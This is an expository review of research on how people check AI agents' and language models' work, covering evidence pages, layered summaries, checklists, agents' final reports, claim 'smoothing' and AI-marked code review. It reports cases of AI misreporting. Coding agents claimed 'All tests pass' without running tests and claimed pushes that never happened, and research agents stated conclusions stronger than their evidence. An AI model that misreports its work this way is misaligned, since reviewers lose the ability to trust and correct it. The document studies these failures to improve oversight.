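HANSEL selected 227 pages across the 96 traces. The researchers had labelled 182 of these as evidence, but not the other 45. HANSEL missed 29 of the 211 pages labelled as evidence, so as many as 29 of the 96 tasks may have lacked at least one page that the reviewer needed. An unnecessary page takes a little of the reviewer's time to read, but a missing page is more dangerous because the remaining pages can look like a complete case.

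The researchers also judged 446 of the 532 highlighted items valid. Some of the others were not on the page, because GPT-5.4 had mistaken the agent's reasoning for page content. A reviewer might notice when a highlighted item is missing from the page. The study did not measure how many important items the system failed to highlight.

HANSEL's instructions tell the model to report the path that led to the agent's answer and to leave out abandoned plans, so some evidence is missing by design. Suppose an agent working for the engineer found a new survey that gave the pipe length as 9 km, failed to open its appendix and went back to an old survey that gave 12 km. The path to the answer includes only the old survey, so everything the engineer sees will support the 12 km figure, even though the trace contains the document that would refute it. A list of abandoned pages with a reason for each would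 take longer to read but could reveal the problem.

No selection from a trace can include a page that the agent never visited. Live pages help a little, because the user can keep searching from where the agent stopped. If there are no pages to show for a claim, the user can at least see that it has no source. In one trace, the agent named the bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia from what it called "domain knowledge", without visiting a page to support the answer. HANSEL would have no pages to show for that answer.

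Links in a written report can expose omissions if they also show which source passages the report covers. In the system by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the reader can hold down a key to highlight every passage of the notes that the summary covers. The unhighlighted passages are missing from the summary, and the reader can decide whether they matter. This works well for 300 words of notes, but the engineer's 25 documents would contain thousands of passages that don't need to be in the report.

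### Confirming a step without questioning it

Interviews with HANSEL's users revealed a different failure, in which some people mostly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted its answer without looking closely at whether it had done them correctly. Others treated the restored pages as a starting point and investigated further.

This could happen in the Detroit example. The user expects the agent to enter a location, choose the student filter and sort by price, and the page shows all three steps highlighted in red. The location is wrong, but only someone who compares it with the original request will notice. Links to documents carry the same risk. If the engineer clicks on "12 km" and sees "12 km" in a survey, she has confirmed that the report copied the number correctly, but not that the survey covers the right district or that no later survey has replaced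 it.

Repeating a task from scratch gives reviewers some protection, because they make their own choices before seeing the agent's. In about a quarter of the successful trials with the ordinary interface, people went straight to a separate browser and did the task themselves. Nobody started this way in the successful trials with HANSEL, and in 96% of those trials people went directly to an evidence page. This probably explains much of why people were faster with HANSEL, but it also means they usually saw the agent's choices first.

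Zhang and colleagues suggest that future interfaces could flag steps where errors are likely or require the user to inspect particular evidence before accepting an answer, but they did not test either idea. As a simpler precaution, the engineer could write down the district, date and unit she expects before she opens a link. She could then compare the source with her own list instead of with the report. This would add perhaps 15 seconds per claim.

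## Summaries and layers of detail

A summary lets a reviewer decide where to look before reading everything. At 240 words a minute, a 40-page report of 16,000 words takes over an hour to read, while a one-page summary takes less than two minutes. But if the summary leaves out a wrong claim, a reviewer can't find the error by reading the summary, however carefully.

Suppose the summary repeats eight of the report's 40 claims, and four of the 40 are wrong. If the AI system's choice of claims is unrelated to which ones are wrong, the summary has a 39% chance of containing none of the four. The engineer could then check the whole summary against the sources and find no errors.

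A summary can also add errors. If the report correctly gives the pipe length as 9 km and the summary gives 19 km, a reviewer who checks only the report will approve it, and a manager who reads only the summary will act on the wrong figure.

Specific details seem the most likely to go missing from summaries. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models by asking them to summarize whole novels in answer to particular questions. The researchers had sorted the facts in each passage into themes, supporting ideas and specific details, and the models recalled the specific details worst. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and newer ones may recall more. A pipe length is a specific detail, and one wrong length could change the engineer's decision.

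### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI describe an early system of layered summaries. They wanted people to judge summaries of whole novels, but requiring them to read each book first would have made the data more than 50 times as expensive. They therefore trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually three rounds after the first.

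During training, people judged each summary only against the text it summarized. Above the lowest layer, that text was itself a set of summaries, so a judge could work quickly without knowing the book.

An error can pass through all these checks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge at the next layer would see a marriage proposal in both the input and the output, and would correctly call the new summary accurate to its input.

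Small error rates also compound across layers. If each of four layers corrupts 5% of the facts that reach it, about 19% of the facts in the final summary will be wrong, although the judges at each layer will see only a 5% error rate. Wu and colleagues found that people who had read the books rated the final summaries significantly lower than judges had rated the summaries at any single layer. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human-written summaries did, but the model's average score was well below the human average.

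Layered summaries can also omit a pattern that no single passage makes obvious. Wu and colleagues give the example of a book in which small hints of love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary, together form a main theme. Similarly, eight chapters of the engineer's report might each mention one missing repair record. The chapter summaries would leave these gaps out, even though together they could mean that the repair data are unreliable.

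The layers do make it easier to look up a fact. A reader who doubts something in the final summary can trace it to the original passage by reading at most about 30 short summaries, instead of a 100,000-word book. *TreeReader* (2025) uses a similar structure for academic papers and makes the lookup faster by showing a reference to the source when the reader points at the end of a key point. Both systems still depend on the reader doubting a fact before she looks it up.

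### What people miss in an agent's trace

Agents that browse the web produce long traces, and their interfaces often add summaries to make the traces readable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these agents' work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that lists its planned steps, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and saves screenshots.

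In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

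These failures involve both the person and the agent, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors. Someone could spot the estimate and still fail to make the agent correct it. People did much better on an easier task, ordering a pizza, where one of nine attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

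Participants complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. But a shorter trace would have exposed the estimated price only if it kept the estimation step and made clear that the number was a guess.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions.

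For the aquarium question, a flowchart would show the agent opening the price page and calculating the total. A specification would list "price for a child of five" as a requirement and "family lives outside Washington" as an assumption.

Participants saw three answers with each design, two wrong and one correct, and could always open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
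| Right verdict on wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right verdict on correct answers | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |
| Visits to the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The counts, which come from the published percentages, are better for the specification. But each design had different tasks, so the two wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. The gap between the flowchart and the specification is also only about 1.8 standard errors.

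People also took about a third longer with the specification than with the other designs, and they went back to the full trace more often. Some found the specification confusing because it separated the requirements from the order of events. That confusion may have helped because it led them to check the evidence. If so, a clearer specification could be less effective.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

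Six of the 12 participants in the second study said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. HANSEL's users did something similar when they confirmed the expected steps and looked no further.

A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. To compare the cost of aquarium tickets, a careful agent would open the aquarium's website, find the prices and multiply by the number of visits. An agent that guesses one of the prices takes nearly the same steps, and a reader can't tell the two apart from a summary like "found the prices".

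Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of correct runs and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should lower the reviewer's estimate that the answer is wrong from 50% to only 47%, while seeing an unreasonable one should raise it to 75%. It therefore makes sense to reject an answer because the agent used the wrong website, but not to accept one just because it used the right website.

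Visible evidence had a similar effect. Four participants defended wrong verdicts partly by pointing to the evidence on the screen, and several did not open every screenshot when a claim had more than one. But participants also used the process shown in the summary to find real errors, such as a missing step, so removing the process would take away a useful check.

### A checklist linked to the trace

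The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

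Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

The researchers reported effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

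| | Standard trace | New interface | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Time when people rejected a wrong answer | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
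| Confidence when people accepted a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as without it, according to counts derived from the published percentages and average ratings. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People took about 41 seconds less when they caught an error, though the interval includes zero. Across all answers, they took only about 12 seconds less on average.

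The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, average confidence was almost the same in both cases. The evidence is thin, since there were only 11 missed errors in each condition and the interval only just excludes zero. But if the effect is real, reviewers using the new interface would have less reason to recheck the wrong answers they had accepted.

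Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. Each tick only repeated the agent's claim to have met a requirement, but it looked like the result of a check. One participant predicted that in everyday use they would check a few requirements and feel reassured that the rest were met. Another accepted the results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them, again mistaking a reasonable process for a correct result. An interface could use a different symbol for requirements that an independent program has confirmed.

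The case for listing assumptions is stronger, because the list can reveal choices that a list of actions leaves implicit. In the engineer's report, "assumes that the 2015 survey is still current" would give her something specific to check. In the second study, participants praised the assumptions and used them to find some errors. In the third, three participants said they disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them.

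### What agents leave out of their own reports

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a short message about what it did, and many developers read little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with automatic logs of what the agents had done. The logs covered 5,851 sessions from real software projects and recorded 355,942 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

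On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, while the typical message made four claims. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I read the configuration files" counted as one action even if the agent had read ten files. The figure therefore mostly reflects how short the messages are. In a second test, a language model tried to work out from the message alone what types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on average, where a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

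Messages left out slightly more of the agent's actions in sessions where a developer later changed or removed its code. The difference was only about 1.6 percentage points, so a reviewer can't use a message's completeness to judge which sessions need a closer look.

The study also asked whether messages describe the agent's plan instead of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the final report *R* into lists of action types and calculated

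$$\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where LCS is the largest number of steps that two lists share in the same order, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If it then reports all three steps, the report matches the whole plan and two thirds of the log, and the result is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive number means that the report is closer to the plan.

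The median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further the work departed from the plan, the closer the report was to the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The arithmetic may explain some of this correlation, since a log that has little in common with the plan will often have little in common with any report. Controlling for list length barely changed the result, but doesn't rule out this problem. The measure is also coarse, with only six types of action and about four claims per report.

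Individual cases show more clearly how a message can mislead. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared code, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to have a model count unsupported claims like these, but it found support for 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human checker found support for 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion about how often agents' reports are false.

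Such messages are still useful to a reviewer because each claim about a result gives her something specific to look up, such as the test run behind "All tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces could automate this check by marking any claimed result that no action in the log could have verified.

### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

A research report is also a summary of its sources, and it can omit their qualifications even when its citations are sound. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing". A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence. Some of them support it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

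Suppose three studies find that relining old pipes reduces leaks in clay soil, and a fourth finds no benefit in sand. The summary "relining reduces leaks" leaves out the soil type. An engineer who checks it against any of the first three studies will find support for it. To discover the omission, she has to look for evidence against the claim or notice that all three studies concern clay.

Singha Roy and colleagues built a program that extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents for evidence about them. One AI agent looks for support, and another looks for limits, exceptions and contradictions. The program compares the evidence topic by topic, and an AI judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

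The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of research questions, and every system materially smoothed at least 22% of its conclusions on every set. On the largest set, the share ranged from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some of the smoothed conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the original test. Others relied on the assumption that methods which had worked separately would also work together, or used words such as "definitively proves" for evidence that was still mixed.

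These percentages depend on the AI judge. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and the judge agreed with one of them about as often as the two people agreed with each other. But that person confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge called materially smoothed, so many of the flagged claims are open to dispute.

One likely cause is that the agents rarely open the documents they cite. On the largest set, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They worked mostly from short extracts from their search tools, which may omit limitations stated later in a document. The researchers then gave each model the full documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence, or both.

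| Materially smoothed conclusions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination cut the share by more than half for both models but made the reports 30–40% longer. The extra length may be worthwhile, since a reviewer can read a condition such as "in clay soil" in a second but could need an hour to discover it herself. The study didn't test whether people notice smoothed claims or make better decisions with the more careful reports.

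### Hiding detail until the reader opens it

Designers often try to keep both the short version and the detail through progressive disclosure, showing the main points first and letting the reader open the rest. Meta tested this in code review in two randomised trials in late 2024. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a patch, a small code change that fixes the problem and is meant to save the code's author work.

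In the first trial, the tool showed its patches to both authors and reviewers. Code spent 5.5% longer in review than code in a control group without AI patches (*p* = 0.029). Reviewers also spent 6.7% more time looking at the code, according to the table of results, though the paper's text gives 5.5%. They told the researchers they felt they had to vet every patch before approving the change. Reviews took longer when the tool showed more patches, even if nobody accepted or rejected them.

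In the second trial, the team collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, but kept showing them to authors. Time in review was only 0.42% longer than in the control group, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.86). Authors applied patches for about the same share of comments in both trials, 10.7% and 10.5%.

This is good evidence that visible extra material slows reviewers down, and the second design appears to have solved that problem. The comparison between the two designs is a little weaker than either trial alone, because the trials ran one after the other. Neither trial measured errors. If reviewers in the first trial had been catching bad patches, collapsing the patches could have let more bad ones through, and some of the time saved would have come from reviewers checking less.

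The patches were also unusual because reviewers could do their main job without them. A collapsed section of the engineer's report might contain the claim she needs to check, and its one-line summary could lead her to skip it, as a misleading group label can.

An interface can reduce this risk by keeping warnings in view while it collapses ordinary detail. The checklist by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this by showing how many requirements the agent had met, contradicted or left unresolved, and how many assumptions it had made. But two participants distrusted the overview when it listed few or no assumptions, because they suspected that it had missed some. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an agent can't list an assumption that it doesn't recognise.

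## Highlights, confidence marks and AI review notes

A list of assumptions points the engineer to a few places in a long report. Highlights, confidence labels and review comments can point her to any passage. They keep the whole text visible, unlike a collapsed section, and in its original order, unlike a risk-first report. But time spent on marked passages leaves less for the rest, so the value of the marks depends partly on how carefully she checks the unmarked text.

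### A model of marked and unmarked errors

Let *r* be the share of errors that the marks cover, *h* the hit rate on those errors, and *u* the hit rate on the others. Then

$$\text{overall hit rate} = rh + (1-r)u$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors when nothing is marked. If marks cover 60% of the errors, and she catches 80% of those and 20% of the rest, the share she catches overall rises to 56%. If marks cover only half the errors, and she catches 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it falls to 45%. In both cases she does much better on the marked passages, so the marks will probably seem helpful to her.

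If *b* is her hit rate without marks, then marks help only when

$$u > \frac{b - rh}{1-r}$$

In the first example, she comes out ahead if she catches more than 5% of the unmarked errors. In the second, she needs to catch more than 20%.

*u* can fall if she runs out of time for the unmarked text or takes the absence of a mark as a sign that a passage is correct. That inference is partly reasonable, because a good marking program leaves fewer errors in the unmarked text, but it makes her less likely to catch those that remain.

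Marks can also help a single reviewer catch more errors but make a pair catch fewer. Without marks, two people who each catch 50% of errors independently will together catch 75%. With the marks from the first example, they will together catch 96% of the marked errors but only 36% of the unmarked ones, or 72% overall. The pair does worse even though each person has improved, because both now tend to miss the same errors.

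### Starting from an AI-written review

The best test of this trade-off comes from programming. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs. Most of the problems, such as duplicated code or inaccurate documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing.

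Developers started their reviews from nothing, from a review written by GPT-4, or from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the last of these themselves, had GPT-4 reword it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews for each starting point.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
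|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review provided | | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 gave developers 42% of the planted problems at the start, yet their final reviews included no more of them than the reviews of developers who started from scratch. Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. If they kept the same share of its points about planted problems, those points account for about 37 percentage points of the 50% in their final reviews, and the developers found only about 22% of the problems GPT-4 had missed. If they kept all of its points about planted problems, they found only about 14% of the problems it had missed.

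These estimates mix averages with medians. GPT-4 may also have found the easier problems, in which case developers working alone might also have found fewer than half of the problems it missed, and the drop in *u* could be smaller than it looks. The sample is small too. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the GPT-4 review, calculated from the published regression, runs from halving the odds of finding a planted problem to doubling them.

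The locations of the comments support the idea that the AI review narrowed people's attention. Individual reviews covered a similar amount of code in all three conditions, but developers without an AI review commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. This pattern would make a second reviewer less useful.

Reviewers with GPT-4's help reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were less serious. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional points 1.6, though their agreement with each other was modest. In one program, GPT-4 missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 when the user asked for base 16.

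The differences in time and confidence were not significant, but even the complete review did not appear to save time. Reviewers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Because that review contained only real problems, the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers would have accepted false reports from such a trusted source.

Evidence from everyday use is similarly mixed. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a field study of an AI review tool, 68.8% of surveyed developers perceived a minor improvement in code quality, but pull requests took longer to close overall. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing problems the tool found.

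### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have studied a related problem for decades. After finding one abnormality in an image, a reader becomes more likely to miss another. Researchers traditionally called this "satisfaction of search" because they first thought readers felt satisfied and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence under the newer name, which doesn't assume a cause.

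The error can be serious. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman whose mammogram showed an obvious mass in the right breast. The readers overlooked a subtler sign in the left breast that turned out to be a second cancer.

Researchers have disputed whether people stop early. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that work by Berbaum and colleagues refuted the idea. In one of their experiments, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with a conspicuous nodule added as on the same X-rays without it, but missed more of the original abnormalities.

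A later experiment by Berbaum's group suggests that total time can hide the change. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers of chest CT scans spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, with no significant difference in total time. A company that recorded only its reviewers' total time on each AI report could miss a similar shift from unmarked to marked text.

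Hollingworth and colleagues then ran their own test with faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture came in three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, so the researchers could compare how often people found the same hard face with and without the easy one. Participants had to average about 30 seconds a picture. Sixty people without medical training and a smaller group of radiologists both found fewer hard faces when an easy one was also present.

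People also tended to stop searching early after finding the easy face, and those who stopped soonest showed the largest effect. This is good evidence that early stopping contributes to the extra misses, at least under time pressure. But it may not have caused all of them, since this is a comparison between people, and less careful people may both stop sooner and see less.

Other possible explanations are that finding one abnormality leads people to look for more of the same kind, or that thinking about it uses up attention they need for the next. If the first explanation is true of text, a comment about a wrong unit could help the engineer find other wrong units but make her less likely to notice a missing source. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find specific types of bugs they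 would otherwise have overlooked.

In the radiology experiments, a real abnormality drew the reader's attention, whereas an AI highlight marks only a suspected error. The experiments therefore support the idea that marks could lower *u*, but they don't show by how much.

### Spending a limited number of checks

When the engineer has time for only ten checks, marks can help her choose which ones to make. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking long AI answers for people who could make only five checks. The answers were biographies, accounts of events and explanations of scientific topics, all written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

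The simpler interface labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens instead highlighted particular words, sentences or passages, and also pairs of statements that seemed to conflict. It listed them in order of priority, with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggestion for checking it. For most of these marks, the priority score was

$$S = 1 - P(\text{the statement has factual support})$$

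The program estimated this probability from signals the model produced as it wrote, such as the likelihood it assigned to each word. The sentence labels in the simpler interface came from the same program, so the comparison mainly tests ways of presenting the scores.

Eighteen people each checked one answer with each interface. They imagined handing the answer to a teammate and wrote a note on what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

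| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average task time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on correct statements, of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements on checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 5.56 | 3.94 |

All these differences were significant except the one in correct judgements. People chose what to check much better with U-Lens than with the labels. The figures on checks seem to come from 16 people, because 18 whole numbers can't average 1.75 or 0.13. If so, 78 of 80 checks with U-Lens went to statements that contained errors, compared with 52 of 80 with the labels.

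Mei and colleagues did not report what share of all the errors people found, so the result gives no estimate of *u*, though several participants thought it had fallen. One said of an unmarked sentence containing an error that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six worried that going from mark to mark had broken up their reading and weakened their grasp of the whole answer. But 13 said that U-Lens drew attention to details they would have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace.

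The study also had no condition without marks. It shows that specific, ranked marks are better than a label on every sentence for deciding what to check, but people reading plain text might have found different errors.

The nearly perfect record on wasted checks may not carry over to newer models that make fewer mistakes. Suppose a program marks 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. In a report with four wrong claims out of 40, it will mark 3.2 wrong claims and 1.8 correct ones on average, so 64% of its marks will be on wrong claims. If only one claim is wrong, that share falls to 29%, although the program is just as good at telling wrong claims from correct ones. The engineer may then start to ignore the marks, which would lower *h* as well.

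### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

Some marks also include a conclusion, such as "this claim is false", with reasons. These marks can mislead a reviewer even about the passage she is examining.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. One group saw only the claim, while three others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 explanation with its verdict, or both. A fifth group saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim.

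People's accuracy rose from 59% with the claim alone to 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 with passages. But GPT-3.5's verdict was right for only 78% of claims, and the averages don't show how accurate people were on the other 22%.

| People saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
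| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the group averages. They count disagreeing with the AI's verdict as the positive response, whether or not people had seen that verdict. All four kinds of help improved people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones by fairly similar amounts, but the criterion *c* differed more. People who read a single explanation needed much more evidence to disagree with the AI, so they did best when it was right and worse than chance when it was wrong.

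When people did catch a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one GPT-3.5 explanation labeled as false a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that supported the claim.

If these accuracy rates stayed the same however often the AI was wrong, explanations would give a higher average accuracy than passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. That may be good enough for sorting many low-stakes claims, especially given the time saved. But a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes needs to be accurate when the AI is wrong, and passages were clearly better in those cases.

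Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, examined this choice in more detail at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models, and careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web got 87.7% right. Ordinary online raters, who could also search the web, got 75.1% right individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

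The AI was less reliable when its confidence was low. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Giving people only those sentences and accepting the AI's verdict on the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

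A system can also use a confidence mark to decide which claims a reviewer sees, instead of showing her the number and hoping that she interprets it well. The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes, which would count in the formula as unmarked errors with a *u* of zero.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, with an average of 72 people in each condition. Only one significantly improved average accuracy. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

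| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |

People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, without its evidence or reasoning, did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the confidence scores were low and fairly accurate. Showing the verdict alone caused no statistically significant drop in performance. Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided overreliance but didn't help when the AI was right.

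These results fit those of Si and colleagues. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences, and it would have to be right on roughly 70% before explanations gave higher average accuracy than passages. In both experiments, the results are split by whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. This split doesn't show what share of false claims people caught, because an AI can also be wrong by rejecting a true claim.

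The benefit of showing evidence alone is uncertain. With nine comparisons, one result at *p* = 0.023 could easily arise by chance. A follow-up with 264 people used majority votes and raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but it compared their votes with unaided votes from an earlier round, and many of the raters may have improved with practice in between.

Unaided raters improved with practice, judging 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in a later round, up from 75.1%. Evidence alone no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A company that tests its marks on new reviewers could therefore choose a design that makes reviewers less accurate once they have experience.

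### Spotlights on AI-written code

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a system that marks the parts of a code change most in need of human attention. It also summarises the developer's purpose, or "intent", from the conversation with the coding agent. To measure "drift" from that purpose, a model that hasn't seen the conversation describes what the finished code does, and another model compares this description with the summary of intent. If a developer asked for a search box and the agent also deleted a login check, the drift score should rise.

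The "spotlight" feature picks out places that may contain a problem, checks each one in a second pass, and shows the most severe problems. It favours correctness, security and performance over style, in response to a gap the researchers found at Meta, where security made up 19.1% of human review comments but only 2.0% of AI ones. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the human sample contained only comments that had led to a change, while the AI sample included ones that people had ignored.

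The researchers tested the spotlight against past human comments on 298 code changes, 208 of which had a known problem. In 9.8% of those 208, one of the spotlight's top five marks fell on the site of a real defect, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. The spotlight's findings matched 9.7% of the known problems, compared with 3.3% for the existing reviewer.

That is a threefold improvement, but *r* is still only about 0.1. If a reviewer normally catches half of all errors and catches 80% of the marked ones, she must still catch at least 47% of the unmarked ones to avoid a net loss, so even a slight loss of attention to the rest of the code would cancel the benefit. The true *r* may be higher, since the test gave no credit for real errors that human reviewers had missed.

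At Meta, Maddila and colleagues mostly measured approval and behaviour. They did not measure whether the spotlight helped reviewers find more errors. Engineers approved of 101 of the 112 intent summaries they rated. Code authors who saw a drift score reduced drift between versions by 5.76 points more than others did, on a 100-point scale. But they had chosen to use the new interface, and the *p* value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

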